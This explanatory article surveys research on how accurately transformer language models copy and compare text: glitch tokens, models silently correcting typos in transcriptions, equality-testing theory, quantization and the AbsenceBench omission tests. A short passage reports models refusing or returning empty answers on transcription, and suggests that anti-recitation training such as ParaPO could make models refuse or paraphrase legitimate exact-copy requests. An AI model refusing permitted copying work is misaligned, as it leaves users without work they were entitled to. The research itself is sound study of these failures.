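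The share of words to be replaced had the strongest effect. In Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the odds of losing the place were 100 times as high when every word had a replacement as when very few did, and the increase was far larger in the other models. This would make sense if the models copy by matching context, because each replacement puts a word into the answer that doesn't occur at that place in the source, so the latest words no longer show where to continue. Kutomanov did not test this explanation, and replacing words is also harder than plain copying in other ways.

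Alignments of this kind can distinguish between the two accounts better than exact-match scores can. If noise mainly makes the model choose wrong words, most errors should be isolated substitutions. If the model mainly loses track of its position in the text, the errors should be omissions, repeats and early endings, as they were in GPT-4o mini. Both accounts can be true if accumulated noise makes the model attend to the wrong position.

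### Are the test strings too artificial?

Wen and colleagues deliberately chose strings with many repeats, and people rarely need a language model to copy something like 300 b's. Their results are therefore little help in estimating how often a model misquotes an ordinary paragraph.

Even small models can copy ordinary text very accurately. In the test by Veitsman and colleagues described earlier, the smaller Llama and Qwen models copied 500 passages from recent papers without a mistake, though they made errors on repetitive placeholder Latin.

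Zhang and colleagues tested models on more practical material: contracts, scientific papers and Python code, along with random keys. The table shows the share of exact matches before and after fine-tuning on each task.

| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 68.3% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2% | 41.4% | 96.1% | 42.8% |
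| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 90.1% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.5% | 94.5% | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.6% | 98.0% |

The researchers also tested three models from larger families, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best but reached only 56% on contracts.

That score also depends on skills other than copying. The model had to find the right clause, include its heading and numbering, and put the text into JSON, a data format in which quotation marks and line breaks need special codes. A model that copied every word correctly but ended one sentence too late would fail. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from 16% to 96% on contracts, which suggests that most of its failures came from the task's specific requirements, not an inability to copy.

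The random keys test copying more directly, because the task requires little else. Fine-tuning hardly helped Qwen3-4B on this test, raising its score from 54% to 56%, so the model's weakness was probably in the copying. The keys contain little repetition, so small models can also fail on text where context matching should work well.

Results with an add-on called CopyGen support this reading. When the latest output matches a stretch of the source, CopyGen proposes the tokens that follow that stretch and has the model score them. It adjusts the scores where the choice is close and accepts the proposed tokens up to the first one that still falls short. With CopyGen, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B copied 90% of the keys. The model had the information it needed to copy, but on its own it often ranked the wrong token first in close cases.

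A model can also stop at the wrong point when copying from real documents that have no long repeats. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that had to extract a full laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence, apparently because the full stop looked like the end of the passage.

The wording of a request can affect copying accuracy as much as the text being copied. Rephrasing the instructions lowered Qwen3-8B's score on papers from 77% to 56% in one version but left it nearly unchanged, at 78%, in another. Random sampling made much less difference. At a moderate setting, Qwen3-8B still scored 76% to 77% on papers, which is expected if most correct tokens are much more probable than the alternatives. Differences of 10 or 20 points between studies may therefore reflect the prompts more than the models.

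The objection is weakest for structured data. Sensor readings, server logs and tables are often as repetitive as the test strings, and the lists Wen and colleagues used are a simple version of such data. People who need an exact copy of a list are also more likely to notice when it has 498 values instead of 500.

A model that can run programs could avoid copying errors by having a program copy the text. Raju and Netrapalli similarly note that their own tasks are easy for models to solve by writing code. Copying with a program works if the program reads the text from a file. If the text is only in the prompt, the model first has to type it into the program, which is the same copying task.

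## Does it matter which words or symbols are copied?

Even a short text without repetition can be hard for a transformer to copy, because some of its tokens hardly ever occurred in training or because the model has learned to expect slightly different wording.

### Copying a symbol that never occurred in training

A network that copies every symbol in its training data may have learned one general rule or a separate rule for each symbol. The psychologist Gary Marcus raised this problem in 1998 as a criticism of the neural networks of the time. He used the example of the identity function, whose output equals its input, and argued that a network trained on some inputs would not necessarily copy others correctly.

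Suppose a simple network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit of a four-digit binary number. If it trains only on numbers that end in 0, it can learn to return 0110 for 0110 and 1010 for 1010. Given 0111, most people who saw these examples would return 0111, but the network tends to return 0110.

This happens because training changes a connection in proportion to the value of the unit it comes from. The last input unit was always 0, so its connections never changed, while the last output unit learned to give 0 for every input. Training on the first three digits doesn't help, because the last digit has its own connections. More examples that end in 0 wouldn't help either.

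*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) proved that this criticism holds for fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Such networks can't apply a relation between symbols to new symbols, however much data they train on. Transformers can do so for some relations, including whether two symbols are the same (see the next section). Copying is harder for them because the correct answer is a symbol that was never the answer in training.

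Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the input is a single token and the model has to output the same token. The training examples might be A → A, B → B and C → C, and the test D → D. The model has one attention layer and, like many language models, uses the same vector for a token in the input and in the output.

With only one token to attend to, that token gets all the attention weight. The model then reduces to a single matrix M, which combines the value and output weights of all its heads. The score for writing token y after reading token x is

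score(x → y) = eₓᵀ M e_y

where eₓ and e_y are the vectors, or embeddings, of the two tokens. Early in training, the example A → A mainly adds a multiple of e_A e_Aᵀ to M, and the other examples do the same with their own vectors. The score for D → D therefore rises in proportion to

(e_A · e_D)² + (e_B · e_D)² + (e_C · e_D)²

If the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 with d entries, each of these terms averages 1/d. The sum is about 0.3 when d is 10 and about 0.003 when d is 1,000, while the sum for a trained token is always at least 1. When d is large, the embeddings of different tokens are nearly orthogonal, so training the model to copy A, B and C hardly affects how it copies D.

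The theorem covers only the start of training. In that stage, the loss on the training tokens falls, but the loss on an unseen token stops falling as the embeddings get larger. In the researchers' experiments, models with larger embeddings were also worse at copying unseen tokens.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues fix this by giving each head one extra learned parameter, b. They add b times the identity matrix to the head's combined value and output weights. Because the identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, this adds the same amount to the score for copying any token, including D. Training raises b because doing so helps with A, B and C, and the score for copying D rises by the same amount. Without b, the model has to learn to preserve vectors separately for each direction in the embedding space.

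The added term passes on whichever token the head attends to, so it can also help copy a token from elsewhere in the text. An ordinary skip connection can't do this because it only carries forward each position's own vector.

Real models may partly learn this on their own. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that some heads of the pretrained GPT-2 have weight matrices with unusually large diagonal entries, so they resemble the identity matrix. Adding the identity matrix explicitly still helped when the researchers trained a GPT-2 model from scratch. They gave each head two parameters for this, one for copying tokens and one for comparing them, which added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of Wikipedia text and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

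### When the training data treat all tokens alike

An induction head also has to compare tokens to find the right one to copy. D'Angelo and colleagues examined what kind of comparison a head learns when the training data favor no token over another. They call data label-symmetric if renaming the tokens doesn't change how likely a sequence is. For example, ABAC is exactly as likely as CDCB, which has the same pattern.

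Suppose the model's weights also start out without favoring any token, for instance because they are all zero. A and B then have the same effect on every step of training, so nothing can make the model treat them differently. In the matrix that a head uses to compare two tokens, every token must get the same score p when compared with itself, and every pair of different tokens must get the same score q:

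| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | q | q |
| B | q | p | q |
| C | q | q | p |

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so only p − q affects the attention weights. The head can use whether two tokens are equal, but it can't learn a special association between two different tokens A and B.

The proof assumes that the first layer already copies the preceding tokens, that every token has its own coordinate instead of a learned embedding, and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps on the full distribution. The proof doesn't establish how large p − q becomes, or whether the head learns to attend more to matches than to other tokens.

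Ordinary text is far from label-symmetric. Some tokens are thousands of times as common as others, and a model predicts text better if it learns which ones go together. The theorem also doesn't apply to tokens missing from the training data, because label symmetry requires all tokens to be equally common. But it suggests that adding random strings drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary would make a model's lookups more content-independent.

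### Tokens that models can't repeat

Few strings contain tokens that are new to a current language model. Most tokenizers start from single bytes or characters and merge frequent neighbors into longer tokens, so they can always break an unknown word into known pieces. A random password is a new sequence of familiar tokens, so copying it doesn't require the model to output an unfamiliar token.

Tokens that are in the vocabulary but rarely occur in the training text pose the same problem as unseen symbols. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so it can include such tokens. Researchers call such tokens under-trained, or glitch tokens if they cause strange behavior. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of several that Jessica Rumbelow identified in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

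In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) reports that GPT-5, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The answer shares no characters with the original but is close in meaning, much like the paraphrases that models wrote after researchers disabled their token-copying heads. The vocabulary that OpenAI has used since GPT-4o also has tokens for Chinese gambling and spam phrases. GPT-5 recognized only some of these, so Finke infers that some occurred in its training text and others probably did not.

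*From Where Words Come* (2026) traces 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a code model, to variable names and parts of them. A name that is rare elsewhere can get its own token if it appears often enough in a few large code repositories. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, two code models with larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens are non-Latin words or characters. Other under-trained tokens are by-products of merging, such as "rastructure", which is an intermediate step toward "Infrastructure" and seldom occurs by itself.

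The problem persists in open models from 2026. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies and counted an answer as correct only if every byte matched. The models failed on 6.8% to 9.6% of their tokens. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens it failed to repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6.8% |
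| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 | 9.6% |

The problem affects ordinary text much less often than these percentages suggest, because most of the tokens are rare. Some are also fragments of characters and make no sense alone. The Qwen models ran with reasoning turned off.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether the characters or the token itself caused the difficulty. They replaced each problem token in the input with other tokens that spell exactly the same characters. They tried up to eight alternative spellings for each token, kept the best, and checked it with new prompts. On average, this fixed 82% of the tokens that the models had failed to repeat. In a separate copying test on a sample of problem tokens in five models, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 65.7%.

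The models could therefore write many of these strings but couldn't recover them from the original token. Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied a different failure, in which the model has never had to output the symbol. A real model can avoid that failure by writing the same characters with more familiar tokens.

The method doesn't work for every token. About a third of the attempts in the copying test still failed, and 5% of the problem tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no other spelling because they are single bytes or other basic units.

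The evidence is weaker for the newest commercial models. Tang and colleagues cite a user's report of an endless repetition loop in GPT-6, which could have causes other than under-trained tokens. They also cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), which reports strange answers from Claude Opus 5 to a prompt that said "see the below" and then supplied nothing. Hruss thinks the model filled in a prompt that looked unfinished, an explanation that doesn't involve under-trained tokens.

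Better tokenizers could prevent much of the problem. *MUTANT* (2025) fills the last tenth of the vocabulary with sequences of several words instead of increasingly rare word fragments. A small Llama model trained with this tokenizer had far fewer under-trained tokens than one trained with a standard tokenizer of similar size. Finke recommends leaving uncommon strings out of the vocabulary, so the tokenizer would split them into more common pieces.

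### Misspellings and altered quotations

Even when the tokens are familiar, a model may replace unusual wording with more probable wording. Two early tests of this came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks.

Resisting Correction prompts models to repeat their input and gives them examples of correct repetition. The last sentence contains something odd, such as "prios" instead of "priors" or a famous quotation with one word changed. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to the sentence as written and to a corrected version. Small models usually favored the sentence as written, but larger models more often favored the correction.

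In Memo Trap, the model must complete a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. For example, the instruction might be to write a sentence that ends in *heavy*, beginning with "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct next word is *heavy*, but a model that has memorized the proverb may predict *fonder*. Larger models did worse on this task too.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, even when the prompt contradicts it. Training can create very strong expectations about the next token. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a model that continued *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a very short prompt. At each step, the novel's next token was overwhelmingly more probable than any plausible alternative.

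The attention heads that copy and the parameters that store familiar phrases both add to the scores of possible next tokens. Because of the softmax, adding to scores multiplies the odds. Suppose the copying heads favor the source word over the word in a familiar phrase by a million to one, while the stored phrase favors the familiar word by 10,000 to one. The combined odds are then 100 to one for the source word. Greedy decoding copies it correctly, but sampling picks the familiar word about 1% of the time. If the copying heads favored the source word by only 1,000 to one, the combined odds would be ten to one for the familiar word, and greedy decoding would output that instead.

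This would explain why a model can copy an ordinary sentence perfectly but fail to copy an altered proverb. It also implies that a larger model won't necessarily do worse, because scale can strengthen copying as well as memorization.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) later tested larger models and found that, on six of the eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, accuracy first fell with model size and then rose. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy no longer fell steadily with size on any task.

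*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on both copying tasks with different amounts of reasoning. On Resisting Correction, all three models did better when they reasoned for longer. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it, and longer reasoning didn't change its accuracy further. Reasoning helped in most of these cases, perhaps because the model can note that the odd wording is intentional.

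Both tasks use short texts with a single critical word, so they don't measure how often a model alters a long document. The best recent evidence on that comes from scanned documents.

### Corrections in scanned documents

The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compares nine tools that turn PDFs into text, which publishers can convert into braille and other accessible formats. The test document was a 317-page report by Canada's Mass Casualty Commission. It contains a few typos, many proper names and some words in Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous language.

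The consortium first compared the output of Gemini Flash 3.5 with the text stored inside the PDF. About 3.3% of the words differed, but most of these differences were errors in the stored text, such as *COvID* for *COVID* and hyphens left over from line breaks. After checking disputed words against the printed pages, the consortium found four errors by Gemini in about 70,000 words.

Three of the four errors were corrections or changes of spelling. Gemini changed "enable theme to provide" to "enable them to provide" and "would came back" to "would come back", and it respelled a Mi'kmaq place name. In the fourth, the surname *Mae* became *Mac*. The table shows the errors that the same kind of check found for several tools.

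| Tool | Errors per run |
|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14, with English and French enabled | one missing accent |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | three normalized spellings or grammar errors, one wrong surname |
| Marker | seven corrections, the same in every run, and some misread characters |
| Mistral OCR | one place name wrong 3 to 5 times, and a few small changes |
| Equalify Reflow | one corrected typo, about 260 changed quotation marks, and up to three paraphrases |

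ABBYY FineReader is the only one of these tools without a language model. It recognizes characters by their shape and doesn't predict the next word, so it left the typing errors unchanged. The other tools all corrected *theme* to *them*.

Some changes affected facts. Marker turned *denturist*, someone who makes dentures, into *dentist* in all seven of its runs. Mistral OCR turned Portapique, the community where the events in the report began, into *Portuguese* in all five of its runs. In both cases, a common word replaced a rare one that looks similar. Equalify Reflow, in which Claude edits each page against its image, changed *reading* to *hearing* in one run and *firehall* to *firehouse* in another.

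Transcribing an image differs somewhat from copying text from a prompt. If a scanned word is hard to read, expectations about language can help identify it, and the tool has to balance them against the image. The characters in a text prompt are not in doubt. The test also compared only paragraphs that could be matched between the two versions, so it couldn't show whether a tool had dropped an entire odd passage.

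### Inability, habit and refusal

If a model can copy a word but normally changes it, a clearer instruction should reduce the error. The original prompt in the DAISY test gave Gemini detailed instructions about layout but none about keeping the wording. The consortium added a rule to transcribe every character and keep even obvious errors in spelling, grammar and word choice.

In five runs with the new prompt, Gemini made five changes, or about one per 70,000 words. No run got the surname wrong. Gemini could clearly reproduce *theme* and *came*, so its earlier corrections were mostly a habit. The instruction didn't remove the habit entirely, and the remaining changes varied from run to run. One run changed *provided* to *provide*, which hadn't happened with the original prompt. Only one run in five was perfect, so a user couldn't rely on the instruction for an exact copy of the whole report.

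The other tools' errors are harder to classify. Marker made the same corrections in every run, but this doesn't prove that its language model was unable to write *denturist*, because a strong tendency to correct the word would also produce the same error each time. Changing the instruction, or giving the model the same words as typed text, could help distinguish the two.

Models can learn the habit of correcting errors from next-word prediction alone, without training to be helpful, because published text contains far more correct spellings than errors. Most of the models in the Inverse Scaling Prize were trained only to predict text, and they still favored corrections. Later training to write clearly might strengthen the habit, and training to follow instructions might weaken it.

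A model may also fail to detect a misspelling. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) collects examples from November 2025 in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had trouble counting letters in misspelled or invented words. An extra *r* in *strawberry* and a distracting remark in parentheses misled Gemini. Counting letters is harder than copying, though, because a model can copy the tokens of a misspelled word without working out its letters.

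A refusal is a different kind of failure because the model produces no copy. Refusals seem to be rare in transcription tests. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) reports five refusals in one part of its test. In another part, models had to correct the output of older text-recognition software while looking at the image. Claude Sonnet 5 gave three empty answers in 4,930 attempts, even after a retry, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave two.

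The researchers left refusals and Claude's empty answers out of the average error. There were so few cases that including the empty answers would have changed the average by less than 0.001. But if a model refused often, leaving out its refusals would make it look much more reliable than it is.

*ParaPO* (2025) presents a method for training models to reproduce less of their pretraining text, citing the risks of violating copyright and revealing private data. The method targets recitation from memory, but a model produces the same output when a user pastes in a song and asks for an exact copy. Such training could therefore make the model paraphrase or refuse the user's request, even if it is able to copy every word. Researchers could test this by comparing how well a model copies famous passages and equally difficult new ones, before and after the training.

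## Can a transformer tell whether two texts are identical?

A transformer with only two layers can in principle compare two texts exactly. In tests, however, much larger models have often failed to identify lines that researchers removed from a text of a few thousand tokens.

Comparison starts like copying, because the model has to match each token in one text to the corresponding token in the other. It then has to combine thousands of these checks into one answer, and a single mismatch must change that answer. Anyone with the source can locate an error in a copy, but a wrong answer of "same" doesn't show where the texts differ. The model gives that answer whether it matched every token or only registered that the texts were similar, so the only way to check it is to repeat the comparison.

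Answering directly also gives a model less computation to work with than copying does. A model that copies 3,000 tokens runs 3,000 times, once for each token. A model that immediately answers "same" or "different" can use only the computation it did while reading the two texts, and its number of layers limits how many sequential steps that computation can have.

### How much information a comparison needs

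Communication complexity is the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each has only part of the input. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a text of n bits, and Alice sends Bob a message so that he can decide whether the texts are equal. If the message has fewer than n bits, there are fewer possible messages than texts, so some two different texts x and y produce the same message. If Bob has x, he gives the same answer whether Alice has x or y, so he is wrong in one of those cases. An exact check therefore takes as many bits as the whole text. Letting Bob send messages to Alice as well doesn't reduce the total.

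Far fewer bits are enough if Bob accepts a small risk of error. Alice can treat her text as one large number, divide it by a random prime, and send Bob the prime and the remainder. Bob divides his own number by the same prime and compares the remainders. Identical texts always give equal remainders, while different texts do so only if the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. A difference of n bits has at most n prime factors, so for texts of 30,000 bits, or nearly 4,000 characters, choosing the prime from the first 30 million primes keeps the risk to at most 1 in 1,000. The prime and the remainder together take at most 60 bits.

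This fingerprint is reliable for every pair of texts because Alice picks the prime at random. A trained network has fixed parameters, so any short summary it computes is more like a fingerprint made with a fixed prime, and some pairs of different texts will always get the same summary. Such pairs may be rare, so a network too small to compare all texts exactly can still score very well on randomly chosen pairs.

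### Comparing in two layers

*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) uses the argument about Alice and Bob to find out how large a network must be to test equality. A recurrent model reads one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size. After it has read the first text, it has only this memory of the text, which corresponds to Alice's message. The memory must therefore have at least as many bits as the text. A memory of 128 numbers with 64 bits each has 8,192 bits, so it is too small to test equality for all binary strings longer than 8,192 bits.

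A one-layer transformer has a similar limit. The output of an attention head is one sum over the tokens divided by another. Alice can add up the terms for her text and Bob those for his, so they only need to exchange the partial sums. For H heads with m values each, p-bit numbers and N tokens in total, this takes

3mH(p + log N)

bits. If each text contains more bits than that, one layer cannot compare them exactly. The bound rules out only long texts, however. With 4,096 values across all heads and 16-bit numbers, it excludes texts longer than about 23,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072.

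A second layer removes this limit. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction, each token of the second text attends to the token at the same position in the first text, and the feed-forward block checks whether the two are equal. The second layer averages the results, and any mismatch changes the average. The width and the number of bits need to grow only with log N, and the method works for any finite set of symbols.

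If a model averages the comparison results for 3,000 tokens, one mismatch changes the average by only 1/3,000, which the model has to distinguish from small errors in the other 2,999 results. A trained model could instead give mismatches an attention score high enough for one to outweigh thousands of matches.

The theorem gives a separate transformer for each input length, whose first layer always attends half the input length back. Some copying proofs are stronger in this respect, because one set of parameters handles every length up to a maximum (see "Is there a transformer that copies every string?"). The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the solution. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave open what two-layer models can't do, and note that their one-layer argument has no equivalent for two layers.

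Matching by position makes some differences much easier to detect than others. A changed digit produces only one mismatch, while a deleted token shifts everything after it, so most later positions mismatch too. The deletion is therefore easy to detect, but to identify the missing token, the model has to line the texts up again after the gap.

### When one bit of precision matters

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing and processing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, proved that losing a single bit can make an equality test impossible for a very small transformer. It has one layer and one head, and each token's value is a single number. With p-bit fixed-point numbers, this transformer can compare two strings of 2p − 1 bits, but with (p − 1)-bit numbers, it cannot do so under any setting of its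 parameters.

With p = 8, for example, the strings have 15 bits. The head's output depends on two sums, the numerator and the denominator of the attention average. Two 7-bit sums hold 14 bits, one too few to distinguish all 15-bit strings. With 8-bit numbers, the head can use the numerator to check the first half of the strings and the denominator to check the second half.

The theorem assumes that the first string, read as a binary number, is no larger than the second. The input also repeats some bits and is padded with zeros. For a simpler input format, Chakrabarti and colleagues prove a slightly looser result, in which p bits are enough and p − 2 are not.

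More heads and wider values can reduce the precision needed. A layer with 32 heads of 128 values has 4,128 such sums, so by the same count each extra bit of precision adds about 4,000 bits to the strings it could compare. Chakrabarti and colleagues have no comparable result for models with several layers, because researchers lack methods for proving such limits. The two-layer construction needs only a number of bits proportional to log N, so these theorems give little reason to think that quantization makes exact comparison impossible for a language model with dozens of layers.

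Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained one-layer models with two heads to compare strings, then rounded the models' numbers to fewer bits. Before rounding, the models were at least 99.6% accurate. The table shows their average accuracy across ten training runs after rounding. Guessing would score 50%.

| Length of each string | 12 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.99% | 100% | 86.5% | 72.4% |
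| 50 | 97.4% | 99.5% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 94.2% | 71.2% | 58.7% |

Accuracy falls at lower precision, but the drop doesn't match the theoretical limit. By the researchers' count, these models can use up to 40 bits of information at 4-bit precision, which is more than enough for 15-bit strings, yet accuracy was only 72%. Rounding probably damaged the solution the models had learned, though a better one may exist. At 8-bit precision, the count is 80 bits, too few for 100-bit strings, but accuracy was still 94%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a correct answer for every pair.

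Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that their result also helps explain why quantized models lose accuracy on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes recognizing paraphrases. That link is weak because two paraphrases are rarely identical and the quantized models have many layers.

### Same and different for new symbols

Comparing texts also requires comparing individual symbols, and a content-independent method has to work for symbols the model never compared in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers can learn to compare such symbols, whereas fully connected networks cannot.

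Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, reached a more favorable conclusion about simple networks. They trained networks to judge whether two objects were the same, then tested them only on objects absent from training. The networks learned a general rule when each object was a random vector or a vector pretrained on another task, but not when each object or property had its own input unit.

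The network in Marcus's example, trained on binary numbers that always end in 0, fails because each digit has its own input unit. A random vector spreads each object over all the inputs, so training on some objects also affects how the network handles others. This is probably why the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues differs from these experiments. Geiger and colleagues accept Marcus's experiments but reject the conclusion that networks need a built-in equality operation.

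The networks also learned to continue sequences of the form ABA from correct examples alone. A network trained only on single pairs could judge whether two pairs match in structure. AA and BB match because each consists of two equal objects, while AA and BC don't because the objects in BC differ.

These results suggest that a language model can learn to compare two tokens it has never compared before, because its token vectors are more like the pretrained vectors than like separate input units. But the networks received two objects at a time, already separated, so they didn't have to find which tokens correspond or detect one mismatch among thousands.

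### Finding removed lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asks them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 cases come from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes on GitHub. The prompts average only 5,000 tokens.

The score is F1, which penalizes both missed lines and false reports. If 12 lines are missing and a model lists ten, eight of them correctly, its F1 is 2 × 8 / (12 + 10), or 73%. The table shows four of the 14 models, two of them with and without reasoning.

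| Model | Average | Code | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2% | 30.9% | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6% | 40.0% | 96.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 35.7% | 91.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 26.2% | 85.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 36.2% | 57.5% | 54.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7% | 17.3% | 21.9% | 4.9% |

The high scores on numbers may overstate how well the models compare texts. Many of the sequences rise or fall by a fixed step, so a model could find a missing number without using the original. For example, a jump from 117 to 125 in a list that goes up by four shows that 121 is missing. No model scored above 40% on code.

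The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because heavy deletion often removes several neighboring lines, which a model can write out together. Part of the effect may also come from how F1 is calculated. Five false reports give an F1 of 95% alongside 50 correct ones, but 67% alongside five correct ones.

All these models are well over a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

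### Can attention find a gap?

Fu and colleagues propose that omissions are hard to detect because attention works by matching keys, and a line missing from the copy has no key there to match. They offer two pieces of evidence.

The first experiment inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems and code changes, about as often as lines had been removed before. Three models found almost all the insertions in poems, with an F1 of nearly 99.5%, and scored at least 86% on code. Their scores on omissions were 57% lower on average. But a model can spot a line about Hogwarts in a poem without comparing the poem to the original. Inserting lines by the same poet would be a fairer comparison.

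A line missing from the copy is also an extra line in the original, and the original is in the prompt, with keys for all its tokens. The order of the two texts may matter more. In a model that reads from left to right, the original's tokens come first and can't attend to the copy, so their vectors can't record that the copy omits a line. The omission first shows when the copy continues with a different line from the one an induction head would predict. Putting the shortened copy first would test this explanation, because attention from each extra line in the original could then reach the copy and find no match.

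Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems also fell, from 78.8% to 66.1%, when Fu and colleagues moved the instructions from before the two texts to after them. This would be expected if the model does part of the comparison while processing the texts, because it would need the instructions by then.

In the second experiment, the researchers marked each gap, either with the words "missing line" in angle brackets or with ten underscores.

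| Model | No marker | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |

These large gains don't establish that attention is the cause. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where every omission is, which is most of the task. The model then only has to look up the line that followed the previous one in the original, as in ordinary copying. The written marker also helped more than the underscores, although both give the model something to attend to. Even with the best marker, two of the three models scored below 63%, so failing to notice the gaps can't be their only difficulty.

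### Longer and shuffled texts

*No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a newer version of the task that uses passages from old books. The examples range from about 90 to about 720 sentences. The model has to write only the first four words of each missing sentence, so the score depends less on copying long text. Models again had trouble finding scattered single deletions but found large gaps easily.

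In a second task, the two collections contain mostly identical passages in different orders, and the model must find the passages that have no match. It can't pair passages by their position. With 700 passages in each collection, texts in the same order would need 700 comparisons, but checking every pair takes 490,000. A program can avoid most of that work by sorting both lists first, so the task doesn't have to be as hard as checking every pair.

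Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that combines attention with layers of fixed-size memory, on 20,000 examples of each task. They grouped the ordered task with eleven others in which the number of steps grows in proportion to the text's length. The average score in this group fell from 0.91 at 2,000 tokens to 0.79 at 32,000. The shuffled task belongs to a group of ten in which the number of steps grows faster, and whose average fell from 0.85 to 0.51 over the same range.

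The researchers also tested some of the trained models on 128,000 tokens, which is four times the length of the longest training examples but within the context window. On each of five harder tasks, including the shuffled one, scores fell to between 4% and 14% of their level at 32,000 tokens. Training on thousands of examples therefore didn't teach the models to compare shuffled texts much longer than those they had trained on.

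### Comparing short strings

Models can also fail on pairs of single words. In October 2026, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to give the edit distance between two strings, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The distance is zero only if the strings are identical.

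With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the exact distance for 89% of the pairs. The other models did so for between 0% and 43%. Their answers were often off by one, and Qwen3.6-27B tended to underestimate the distance, making strings appear more alike than they are.

Computing the exact distance between two texts is harder than deciding whether they differ, since a model can miscount the differences and still detect that there are some. The palindrome task is closer to an equality test because it asks whether a string equals its own reverse. With reasoning and four examples, Qwen3.6-27B correctly rejected every non-palindrome but recognized only 77% of the palindromes. When it missed one, it was in effect reporting a difference between identical strings. Its perfect score on non-palindromes is weak evidence of precise comparison, because a word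 that isn't a palindrome usually differs from its reverse in several places.

These tests leave out the hardest case for exact comparison, two long texts that are either identical or differ in one character. A test of that case should report false "same" and false "different" answers separately, because a model that always answered "different" would flag every altered contract but could never confirm that a contract is unaltered.

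### What reasoning adds and costs

Reasoning lets a model compare texts piece by piece, with as many steps as it needs. In AbsenceBench, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score by 7.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 2.7. It took about 8,000 extra tokens on average, nearly three times the length of the original document. Gemini's reasoning was almost six times as long as the document. Fu and colleagues suspect that models copy the document into their reasoning to find what is missing. If so, any mistake in that copy can lead to a wrong answer.

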